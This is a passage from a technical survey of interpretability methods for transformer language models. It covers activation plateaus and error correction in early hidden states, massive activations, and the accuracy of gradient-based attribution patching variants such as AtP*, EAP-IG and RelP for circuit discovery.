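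A path can also have a large effect on its own that another path normally cancels. One MLP feature, which responds to line breaks in code, had its strongest positive direct connections from position embeddings. But attention brought the feature a nearly opposite position signal, and the two added up to a roughly constant amount. Changing the position on only one of these paths would make position look far more important to the feature than it normally is.

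A one-layer model can't contain an induction circuit, which needs two attention layers. Turner and colleagues warn that their measurements would take a lot of compute in large models. Even in the one-layer model, a typical connection helped on some tokens and hurt on others, and the team used a billion tokens to estimate the average effect of each sampled connection. The IOI experiments cover only 15 sentence templates. In those sentences, heads 0.1 and 3.0 reduce the model's preference for the right name through the S-Inhibition heads' keys, but the same paths may well improve its predictions on other text.

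## Small perturbations of early hidden states

Patching and ablation replace a hidden state, or part of it, in a single step. A researcher can instead move the state gradually and record when the output changes. In trained models, the output often barely responds at first, then changes abruptly once the state has moved far enough.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran GPT-2 small on ten-token passages of web text and rotated the last token's hidden state after block 0 in random directions, without changing its length. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the state by roughly two thirds of its length. They call the region around a real state where the output barely changes an activation plateau. When they started instead from artificial states, drawn from a normal distribution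 with the mean and covariance of real states, the output began to change immediately.

### Interpolating between two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved a state towards another real state instead of in a random direction. Let A and B be the hidden states after block 0 at the last token of two prompts. The researchers ran the first prompt, replaced A with

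A + α(B − A)

and let the remaining blocks run. At α = 0 nothing changes, and α = 1 gives an ordinary activation patch. They measured the distance

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F is the hidden state that the last block produces at the last token. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve run from 0 to 1.

Janiak and colleagues compared one pair of prompts consisting of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair was flat near both ends and jumped in between. For prompts with similar meanings, such as a pair ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line. They infer that dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that similar prompts share one. The prompts in each pair differ only in their last word, so the regions at this depth may separate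 kinds of words rather than the meanings of whole sentences.

The jump is better evidence for stable regions than the straight line is, because a model without such regions would also give a straight line. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, even for unrelated prompts. Dividing by d(1) also hides how much the output changed overall.

That result comes from a larger test on 1,000 pairs of ten-token passages from English books. In both the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the median curve jumped more sharply in larger models. The jump also became sharper during training, and its sharpness levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one. The two passages in each pair also differ in their earlier tokens, but the patch changes only the last position. So even at α = 1, the model combines B's last state with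 A's context, which no real text would produce.

To see the regions directly, the team took a flat slice through three real hidden states and coloured each point by how similar its output was to each of the three original outputs. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. Later they formed separate patches with narrow borders, and in some slices one patch seemed to split in two. The sharper median curves could therefore come from narrower borders, additional regions, or both.

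Stable regions are much larger than the polytopes described in earlier work on neural networks. A polytope is a set of inputs over which each neuron stays either on or off, so the network is linear there. Between two dissimilar prompts, the output of Qwen2-0.5B usually jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign. Most of those changes evidently make little difference to the output.

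Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain this exception. A later study did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating early states, so the exception may depend on the Gemma version or the kind of perturbation.

### Why computation in superposition would need error correction

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because a theory predicted them. Many researchers assume that a model represents each property of the text, or feature, as a direction in the hidden state, and that it represents many more features than the state has coordinates. This arrangement is called superposition. The directions can't all be orthogonal, so each active feature slightly changes the readings along the other features' directions.

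Hidden states in GPT-2 small have 768 coordinates, so two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.036. If 20 features are active with strength 1, the reading along an inactive feature is about √20 × 0.036, or 0.16, instead of 0. One such error is harmless, but if a layer computes new features from thousands of slightly wrong readings, it adds its own errors to the old ones, and later layers make them worse. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing in superposition must therefore suppress small errors.

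Suppose that later modules ignore any reading below 0.5. A random perturbation of length 0.5 adds only about 0.02 to a typical reading, so later modules ignore it, which would explain the plateau. A perturbation of the same length along one feature adds the full 0.5 to that feature's reading, which is enough to reach the threshold. If the perturbation is an equal mixture of two features, each reading increases by 1/√2 of its length, so the perturbation needs a length of 0.71 for either reading to reach the threshold.

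The theory thus makes a prediction about direction as well as distance. Heimersheim and Mendel tested it by moving states towards other real states, on the assumption that two real states differ in relatively few features. The output changed at a smaller distance than with random directions. Heimersheim later became less confident in this result, because work with Daniel Lee suggested that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference.

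### Mixtures of two directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoided comparing feature directions with random ones. They compared each pair of candidate features with mixtures of the same two directions. Their main experiments rotate the state after block 2 of Gemma-2-9B:

a(θ) = cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · u

Here a is the original state and u is a unit vector orthogonal to it. The state's length stays the same at every angle. The researchers measured how far the state had moved by the second-to-last layer and took the median over 30 short prompts. They then recorded the angle at which this median response first crossed a threshold, set for each pair at half the maximum response along the less responsive of its two directions.

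For a pair of directions u₁ and u₂, made orthogonal to each other, they repeated this with mixtures

u(φ) = cos φ · u₁ + sin φ · u₂

If θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles at which the plateau breaks along the two directions alone, and θ is the angle for the mixture, they fitted the exponent p in

(sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁)ᵖ + (sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂)ᵖ = 1

With p = 2 and θ₁ = θ₂, this is Pythagoras' theorem. Only the length of the perturbation matters, so a mixture breaks the plateau at the same length as either direction alone, and any other pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane would work equally well. If θ₁ and θ₂ differ, the boundary is an ellipse whose two axes have different sensitivities. But a quadratic formula of this kind has at most as many separate axes as the hidden state has coordinates, so it can't single out thousands of features in a space with fewer dimensions.

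A higher exponent means that a mixture has to go further than either direction alone. For an equal mixture, when θ₁ = θ₂, the equation gives

sin θ / sin θ₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This ratio is 1 at p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p goes to infinity. That limit corresponds to independent thresholds, as in the example where the required length rose from 0.5 to 0.71.

| Directions tested in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
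|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| Found by searching for a large response | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Differences between random texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

A contrastive direction is the average difference between the states of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The 33 contrastive directions covered natural languages, programming languages and concepts such as wealth and tense. Principal components are the directions along which states vary most. Differences between random texts are the strictest control, because the researchers computed them the same way as the contrastive directions but without a shared concept.

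The gap between features and controls is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture of directions has to be only about 5 percent larger than a perturbation along a single direction to reach the threshold. The contrastive result held in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. It also held for deeper layers, other thresholds and other measures of the output. Across all these variations, the mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63.

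The candidate directions probably only approximate the model's own features, which would lower the exponent p. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. To measure p along true features, they used a small artificial network that denoises 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. Along its known features, p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to those features, p was between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for language models.

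This check supports the measurement more than the theory. The artificial network passes its neurons' inputs through the cube of a hyperbolic tangent, which is almost flat near zero, so it suppresses small errors by design. The check shows that the method detects error correction where it exists, but some other mechanism in a language model could still give the same exponent.

A high exponent p is also not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

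### Sparse autoencoders and synthetic states

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for finding candidate features. It is a separate network trained to approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. This sum is called the reconstruction. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an early state with its reconstruction changed the model's output more than a random change of the same size did, which suggested that reconstructions lose something the model uses.

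The comparison depends on how the random directions are chosen. Real hidden states vary far more along some directions than others, and Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 is much less sensitive to uniformly random directions than to ones that match this variation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) used an improved baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* and found that the effects of SAE errors were no longer unusually large.

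Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested whether hidden states built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents behave like real ones. They moved real states after block 0 of GPT-2 small in 100 steps of length 0.5 and recorded the step at which the final hidden state changed fastest. On average, this was step 41.1 when they moved towards another real state, 41.5 towards the SAE reconstruction of a real state, and 52.5 towards a random vector with matching mean and covariance.

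They then built new states from latents. In the first version, they replaced each of the about 21 active latents in a real state with another that is active about equally often. The fastest change came at step 49.6, closer to the step for random vectors than to the step for real states. In the second version, they also matched the angles between the strongest latent and the others, which lowered the step to 43.5.

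The second version resembles real states as a target for perturbations, but not as a starting point. When states were moved in random directions, the plateaus were flattest around real states. Plateaus around the second version were about as weak as those around random vectors, and plateaus around the first were weaker still. SAE reconstructions of real states did have plateaus, so reconstruction error can't account for the difference. Which latents occur together must matter in ways that neither version captured.

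In the middle layers, synthetic states also differ from real ones in how they relate to each other. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, followed circular paths through pairs of states and measured how much a few layers stretched each part of the path. Between two real states, the layers strongly stretched part of the path, creating a barrier and pushing nearby points towards one state or the other. Paths between two synthetic states usually had no such barrier. As synthetic states passed through more layers, their lengths began to grow at the same rate as those of real states, which the researchers interpret as gradual correction. The growth pattern that distinguishes real states was less consistent in the early layers of some models, so this account may not apply fully just above the embeddings.

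### Massive activations

A few coordinates of a hidden state can be several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. These massive activations often appear in the first few layers and persist until near the output. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that these activations make a model less sensitive to small changes by keeping its neurons away from their switching points.

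A neuron with weights w and bias b switches on or off where w · x + b = 0. The distance from a state x to this boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

A neuron with weights (0.5, 1) and no bias has an input of 0.1 at the state (1, −0.4), so lowering the second coordinate by 0.2 switches it off. If the first coordinate is 100 instead, the input is 49.6 and no small change can switch the neuron off. When enough neurons are this far from switching, the network is linear over a larger neighbourhood of the state.

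The researchers set the largest activations to zero and searched for small changes to the token embeddings that would alter the prediction. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations raised the number of switching boundaries counted near the data from 2,483 to 3,256. The share of predictions that withstood these changes fell from 6.6 to 1.0 percent. Zeroing six random activations left both figures nearly unchanged.

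Accuracy without any attack also fell from 41 to 21 percent, so part of the lost robustness may reflect general damage. Sun and colleagues had earlier found that zeroing massive activations harms a model, while setting them to their average has almost no effect. These activations behave like constants that later layers rely on, and zero ablation is most misleading in such cases.

During the training of Pythia 1.4B, massive activations and resistance to the attack rose together. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gives another reason to think that massive activations serve a purpose. In models that produce their answer from a separate, protected channel, the activations formed again inside that channel.

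However, Fahradyan and colleagues' argument is about polytopes, not the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found, and a state can cross hundreds of polytope boundaries while the output stays nearly constant. Larger polytopes might contribute to plateaus, but no experiment has yet tested this by removing massive activations and measuring plateau width. The explanation also applies only to tokens with massive activations. Every token has them in Pythia, but only a few do in Llama 2, so a plateau at an ordinary last token in Llama 2 would need another cause.

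### Other explanations of plateaus

Transformers normalise a hidden state to a standard size before each module, which could in principle produce a jump. A vector interpolated between two states of equal length is shortest at the midpoint, so its direction changes fastest there. If the two states are perpendicular, the direction turns twice as fast at the midpoint as at the ends.

This effect is far too weak to explain the plateaus. After normalisation, the distance from the first of those states is 23 percent of the total at α = 0.25, 54 percent at α = 0.5 and 83 percent at α = 0.75, so it grows almost linearly with α. Untrained models have the same normalisation but no plateaus, and rotating a state at constant length removes the effect. A version of GPT-2 Large with its normalisation layers replaced by a linear operation gave almost the same curves as the original. That version was made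 by further training an ordinary GPT-2, so the result doesn't rule out that normalisation helped the plateaus to form.

The MLPs are a more likely source of the plateaus. In GPT-2 Large, the plateaus grow flatter and their edges sharper with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Freezing the MLP outputs at their average over the interpolation eliminated the plateaus, while freezing the attention outputs had little effect.

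The choice of measure can create the appearance of a plateau. The KL divergence between two output distributions grows roughly with the square of a small change, so its curve is nearly flat for very small changes. Giglemiani and colleagues found a step-like curve even when they perturbed the final layer, where no later blocks could correct the perturbation. Plateaus measured by distance between hidden states do not have this problem.

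A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that none of the results require superposition. The commenter argued that many slightly different texts should lead to the same prediction, so any model that predicts well must be insensitive to small variations around real states. Heimersheim accepted that superposition might not be the cause, but thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results.

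The exponent p somewhat weakens the objection, since general robustness does not obviously explain why mixtures of features would need a larger perturbation than single features. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that real states may lie on a lower-dimensional curved surface, and that the layers may return nearby points to this surface without representing features as fixed directions.

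### Plateaus and patching results

A plateau can hide a component's contribution from both denoising and noising. Suppose the output changes only as α goes from 0.4 to 0.6, and two components each supply 35 percent of the difference between the corrupted and clean states. Denoising either one alone raises α from 0 to 0.35, and noising either one alone lowers it from 1 to 0.65, so the output doesn't change in either case. Denoising both raises α to 0.7, and noising both lowers it to 0.3, so the output changes completely. If the two components had formed an AND or an OR structure, at least one of the two single-component tests would have detected them.

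These numbers are realistic for GPT-2 small. When Giglemiani and colleagues interpolated from one real state to another, the fastest change came at 52 percent of the distance on average, and usually between 30 and 70 percent. A null result from patching one head, one neuron or a few directions may therefore mean only that the patch was too small to leave the plateau. The plateau is also one reason estimates based on the slope at the original state can fail. The fraction of the gap closed can also mislead, because a component that supplies 60 percent of the difference may close the whole gap.

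A large effect can be equally hard to interpret, because the patch may have carried information about the answer or may only have pushed the state off its plateau. The large Gaussian noise used in causal tracing probably does the latter. If so, later measurements in the same run start from a state without a normal plateau, where small restorations may have larger effects than they would in ordinary text.

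Researchers can test how a patch's effect depends on its size by adding α(h_s − h_b) for a range of α, instead of only the full difference h_s − h_b, and plotting the result. An effect that stays flat at small α and then jumps suggests a plateau, and values of α above 1 can show whether a patch with no effect was too small. To test whether a large effect depends on the patch's content, they can compare the patch with changes of the same size towards unrelated real hidden states. Uniformly random directions are a poor control because models are unusually insensitive to them, so almost any patch would look specific by comparison.

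The right perturbation size also varies between inputs. Finlayson and colleagues added a vector to states in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 to make it continue English text in Chinese. With the best single strength for all inputs, the most probable next token was Chinese in 74.8 percent of cases on general web text. When they chose for each state the strength at which the following layers were least sensitive, the figure rose to 77.9 percent.

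## Gradient estimates of early-layer effects in automated circuit search

Each patch in the experiments above needed its own run of the model. The sweep over layers and positions on the IOI task took only 168 runs, but finer searches soon require a lot of compute. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 direct connections between components in GPT-2 small. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

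Attribution patching replaces the separate runs of activation patching with an estimate based on gradients. Most automated circuit searches now use some version of it, and some of its worst errors occur in the lowest layers.

### A linear estimate of a patch

Let L(h) be the logit difference that the corrupted run produces when one activation has the value h and everything downstream recomputes. Denoising changes h from its corrupted value to its clean one. If the change is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

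L(h_clean) − L(h_corrupted) ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∇L(h_corrupted)

The gradient ∇L is the rate at which L changes with each coordinate of h. A backward pass, which training also uses, computes this gradient for every activation at once. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of every possible patch by running the model forwards on both prompts and backwards once on the corrupted prompt. Nanda, who proposed the method, calculated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than exact patching for testing every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. To estimate the effects of noising, researchers take the gradient in the clean run and reverse the difference.

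Suppose that a head divides its attention between two tokens, and that the output we measure is simply its weight on the first token. That weight is

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the difference between the two attention scores. In the corrupted run s is −8 and the weight is 0.0003. In the clean run s is 4 and the weight is 0.98, so patching s has a true effect of 0.98. But the slope of the curve at −8 is only 0.0003, so attribution patching gives 12 × 0.0003, or 0.004. The head looks irrelevant because the curve is flat where the estimate starts. Using the slope in the clean run gives 0.21, which is still far too low. An activation plateau can hide an effect in the same way.

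### Errors in the residual stream and MLP0

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for attention modules, for the MLPs above block 0, and for the outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns of single heads. The estimates also recovered the broad outline of the known circuit, but they were poor for whole hidden states and MLP0.

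In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. In GPT-2 small, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.98 for attention outputs, 0.75 for hidden states and 0.20 for MLP outputs. MLP0 may be the main reason the MLP correlation is so low. If its exact effect is much larger than that of any other MLP, a bad estimate for that one module is enough to lower the correlation sharply.

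These failures are partly due to the size of the change a patch makes. Because the model normalises hidden states, this size matters only relative to the whole state. A single head usually contributes a small part of the state, while patching the residual stream replaces all of it. Just above the embeddings, the stream contains little besides the embedding and block 0's output, so MLP0's output is also a large part of the stream.

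Normalisation causes a particular error when the patch is large. Take a hidden state with two coordinates, x and y, and let the logit difference be x − y after the state has been scaled to length 1:

L(x, y) = (x − y) / √(x² + y²)

The corrupted state is (0, 1), with a logit difference of −1, and the clean state is (1, 0), with a logit difference of 1, so the true effect of the patch is 2. The gradient at (0, 1) is (1, 0), so the estimate is (1, −1) · (1, 0) = 1, half the true effect. The estimate includes the gain from adding the new content but not the gain from removing the old, because shortening a vector along its own direction has no effect once the model rescales it. Nanda had expected near-perfect estimates for hidden states close to the output, where little computation remains, but normalisation made them inaccurate there too.

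Treating the length √(x² + y²) as a constant during the backward pass changes the gradient to (1, −1) and the estimate to 2. This estimate is exact here because the two states have the same length. Kramár and colleagues expected this change to help with hidden states but left testing it to later work.

Nanda gives a different explanation for MLP0. MLP0 largely extends the embedding, and there are only about 50,000 embeddings. Training never requires the model to handle the points between them, so the slope at "Mary" in the direction of "John" may not indicate what the model does at "John". This explanation is plausible, but he did not test it separately.

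Any such estimate can be checked at the embedding. When two prompts differ in one token, the exact effect of patching that token's h(0) is the whole gap between the two prompts' outputs, which the two forward runs already give. If the estimate there is far from this known value, the estimates for the layers just above are also suspect.

### Flat gradients and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching wrongly ranks as unimportant, using Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Many were queries and keys of attention heads whose weights had saturated, as in the example with σ(s). Their method, AtP*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows:

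score = Σⱼ (A′ⱼ − Aⱼ) · ∂L/∂Aⱼ

Here A contains the attention weights in the clean run, and A′ contains the weights after swapping in one query or key from the corrupted run. In the example, L is the attention weight itself, so this score is exact. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

Other components dropped out of sight because their effects nearly cancel. Suppose that a neuron raises the logit difference by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10 percent, the total becomes 10 − 9.9, or 0.1, and the neuron falls far down the ranking. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's N layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the resulting estimates Îₗ:

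score = (1/(N − 1)) · Σₗ |Îₗ|

In a model with 12 layers, blocking the later layer gives 10, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or 1. Early components have more layers above them through which such opposing effects can run.

The team measured the gain by counting the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects and confirm them by exact patching. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives they had devised, such as patching random groups of components. With the two corrections, it missed fewer important components, and most of the improvement for attention came from the exact weights. Blocking layers helped less when the team averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to differ from prompt to prompt.

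These tests covered only single neurons and parts of single heads, so they don't show that AtP* repairs the estimates for MLP0 or the residual stream. Neither correction addresses normalisation. Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching for components as large as a layer. There are few of these, so patching them takes little compute. For example, patching MLP0 exactly at every position of the 14-token IOI prompt takes 14 runs.

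### A missing connection at the bottom of the circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to connections. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the connection from component u to a later component v as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient with respect to v's input. This is a linear version of path patching for direct links. The researcher keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores.

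Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier algorithm that tests connections by exact patching and removes those with little effect. EAP recovered the published circuit better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but its scores for individual connections were inaccurate. On the Python documentation task, the scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the exact effects and were, on average, about double their size. A search can still work despite such errors as long as the important connections rank near the top.

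Hanna and colleagues found a task where this fails because of one early connection. They prompted GPT-2 small with phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet", used "The key on the cabinet" as the corrupted version, and measured whether the model preferred verbs that agree with the subject. They tested each circuit's faithfulness by giving every connection outside it the value from the corrupted run.

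EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. Hanna and colleagues trace this partly to the connection from the embeddings to MLP0, which the other methods ranked highly but EAP did not. When a circuit omits this connection, MLP0 receives the embedding of "key" instead of "keys". Every later component that depends on MLP0's output then gets the wrong noun, even if the circuit includes the connection from MLP0 to that component.

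Measuring only the overlap between circuits would not have revealed EAP's low faithfulness. At about 250 connections, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than the improved method's circuit did, but it was much less faithful. On the IOI task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained 90 percent of the components in the published circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

### Averaging gradients between two inputs

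The improved method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), takes the gradient at several points between the two prompts. If e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)), for k = 1 to m

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the method needs five backward passes instead of one. In the σ(s) example, suppose s moves evenly from −8 to 4 along this line. The average slope at the five points is about 0.083. Multiplying the unrounded average by 12, the change in s, gives 0.99, close to the true 0.98.

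The gain over EAP varied a good deal across six tasks in GPT-2 small:

| Task | Faithfulness of the circuits |
|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Both methods level off near 0.6, while exact patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Gendered pronouns after a profession | Both exceed 0.8, but exact patching does better up to 500 connections |
| End year later than a start year | EAP-IG is about 0.1 higher for small circuits |
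| Country of a capital | EAP-IG is at least 0.2 higher at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP-IG is faithful at sizes where EAP fails completely |
| Category of an object | EAP-IG is far ahead, and EAP is only about halfway to full faithfulness at 2,000 connections |

EAP-IG's scores also correlated better with exact effects than EAP's did, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. But its typical error was not consistently smaller. The improvement came mainly from ranking a few dozen crucial connections more accurately.

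As m grows, the average gradient times the change in the embeddings approaches the total difference in output between the two prompts. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied to the line from e′ to e. Plain attribution patching has no such guarantee. When the prompts differ in one token, the method's score for that token's embedding therefore approaches the known total effect. The guarantee does not extend to components higher up, because their activations need not move in a straight line when the embeddings do.

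Averaging along the line between the runs also changes how the method treats interactions. Suppose two components, a and b, are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, and the output is their product ab, which is an AND. In the corrupted run, both gradients are 0, so the estimate misses both components, as exact denoising does. In the clean run, both gradients are 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the total effect is 1. Averaged along the line, each gradient is ½. For an OR, with output a + b − ab, the gradients are 1 in the corrupted run and 0 in the clean run, but each average is again ½. Integrated gradients therefore detect both components in either structure and divide the effect equally between them.

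### Whether the points in between are real inputs

Hanna and colleagues point out that a blend of two prompts can exist only as embeddings, not as text. For example, there is generally no token whose embedding is halfway between those of "keys" and "key". The gradients at such points are therefore open to the same objection as the noised embeddings in causal tracing.

The EAP-IG paper also tested a baseline that averaged the gradients from the clean and corrupted prompts, without any blends in between. It did about as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from adding a gradient at a second real input rather than from the blends. In the product example, averaging the gradients at the two ends also gives exactly ½, which may help explain why the baseline does so well.

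The exception was subject–verb agreement, where the connection from the embeddings to MLP0 had been a major problem. Perhaps the important gradients there are near zero at both ends. In the example with σ(s), averaging the slopes at the ends gives an estimate of just 0.11, and the effect shows up only at points in between.

If the output jumps between two inputs, five points may be too few. For example, if the whole change occurs within one tenth of the line, the slope there is ten times the average. Five evenly spaced points then either miss the jump and give an estimate of 0, or hit it once and give twice the true effect. However, faithfulness hardly changed when Hanna and colleagues varied m from 3 to 50 on three tasks. They suggest that their clean and corrupted prompts produce similar activations, which would fit the nearly straight curves from interpolating between similar prompts.

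Hanna and colleagues also tried a variant by Marks and colleagues that interpolates each component's output instead of the embeddings. It worked about as well but was slower, because the number of runs grows with the model's depth. It also has the same problem, since a point between two MLP0 outputs is no more likely than a point between two embeddings to be one that a token produces.

### Relevance patching

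Rezaei Jafari and colleagues stay with one real prompt and change the backward pass. Their relevance patching (RelP) scores a component as

(h_patch − h_original) · ρ

where ρ replaces the gradient. It comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output back through its layers and divides it among the inputs at each step. Two of its rules are especially relevant here. One treats the length in each normalisation as a constant, which is the correction that made the two-coordinate example exact. The other concerns GELU, the function that GPT-2's neurons apply to their input x. GELU multiplies x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and the rule treats that factor as constant. In effect, it uses the slope of the line from zero to the neuron's current output instead of the slope of the curve at that point.

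The table shows the correlation with exact patching on the IOI task, first for attribution patching and then for RelP:

| Model | Hidden states | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
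| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The gains are largest where Nanda found the largest errors, and maps of the individual scores show that the estimate for MLP0 improved in both GPT-2 models and in Pythia. RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. These experiments apply the rules together, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from normalisation. The estimates for Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the comparison, remain mediocre.

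RelP does not solve the problem of flat gradients in every case. When a neuron is switched off, with x well below zero, Φ(x) is close to 0, and so is ρ. RelP can therefore still estimate little effect for a patch that would switch the neuron on.

In a second test, the researchers used RelP to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia 70M. The circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. This result gives little evidence about early layers, however, because the researchers followed earlier practice and excluded the first third of each circuit from the evaluation. They did so because components there tend to process specific tokens that may not recur in the test sentences.

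### How embeddings enter the circuits

Hanna and colleagues' graph runs from the embeddings to the logits, and their search begins at the logits. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring connection into a component already in the circuit. Afterwards, they repeatedly remove any component that has no remaining input, since all its information would come from the corrupted run. At 100 and 200 connections, this pruning removed everything from EAP's circuits for subject–verb agreement.

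Every surviving circuit must therefore include the embeddings, whatever the task, so their presence is not a finding. Which components receive the embeddings directly, and at which tokens, is more informative. EAP and EAP-IG, as these studies used them, identify the components but not the tokens, because a connection in the circuit, such as the one from the embeddings to MLP0, is included at every position.

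*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that merging positions also distorts the ranking. A connection with a score of 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of 0, while one with small scores of the same sign at many tokens can get a large total. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, 17 percent of the top 1 percent of connections changed when the researchers prevented scores at different positions from cancelling. Only about 4 percent changed between samples of the data with the same method.

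Their method scores each connection separately at each position and adds the connections that attention makes between positions. For those, it swaps one query, key or value vector, computes the head's new output z* exactly, and estimates the effect as

(z* − z) · ∇L

where the gradient is taken with respect to the head's output z. As in AtP*, the softmax is exact and only the rest is linear. The resulting circuit can contain a link such as the one from the first piece of a split word to the last.

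Position-aware circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections. One task gives GPT-2 small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and tests whether it chooses an end year after 41. The corrupted prompt changes the start year to 1701.

Part of this reduction comes from the prompt design. States before the token "41" are the same in both runs, so leaving out connections among those tokens changes nothing, and neither does leaving out connections from the embedding at any unchanged token after it. A position-aware search can drop all these connections, but they still count toward the size of an ordinary circuit. For the embeddings in this task, then, the search confirms which token the researchers changed. It is more informative about connections after block 0 has spread the difference to other positions.

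Real prompts vary in length, so the same position can have different roles in different examples. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans and treat a span as one position, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. A language model can propose the spans, and its proposals worked better when it also received a mask marking the tokens whose embeddings had a large gradient. Without the mask, it put all four digits of the start year in one span, but with the mask it separated the last two from the first two, as in the human design.

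Spans limit what a circuit can show about early layers. A circuit that treats "Black Plague" as one position includes or excludes all connections of a given kind within the name together, so it can't show how the early blocks assemble the name.

### Circuits across examples and tasks

If a circuit describes how a model performs a task, it should be similar across examples of that task and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples from each of six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. For each example, they selected the 10 percent of heads and MLPs with the highest scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples.

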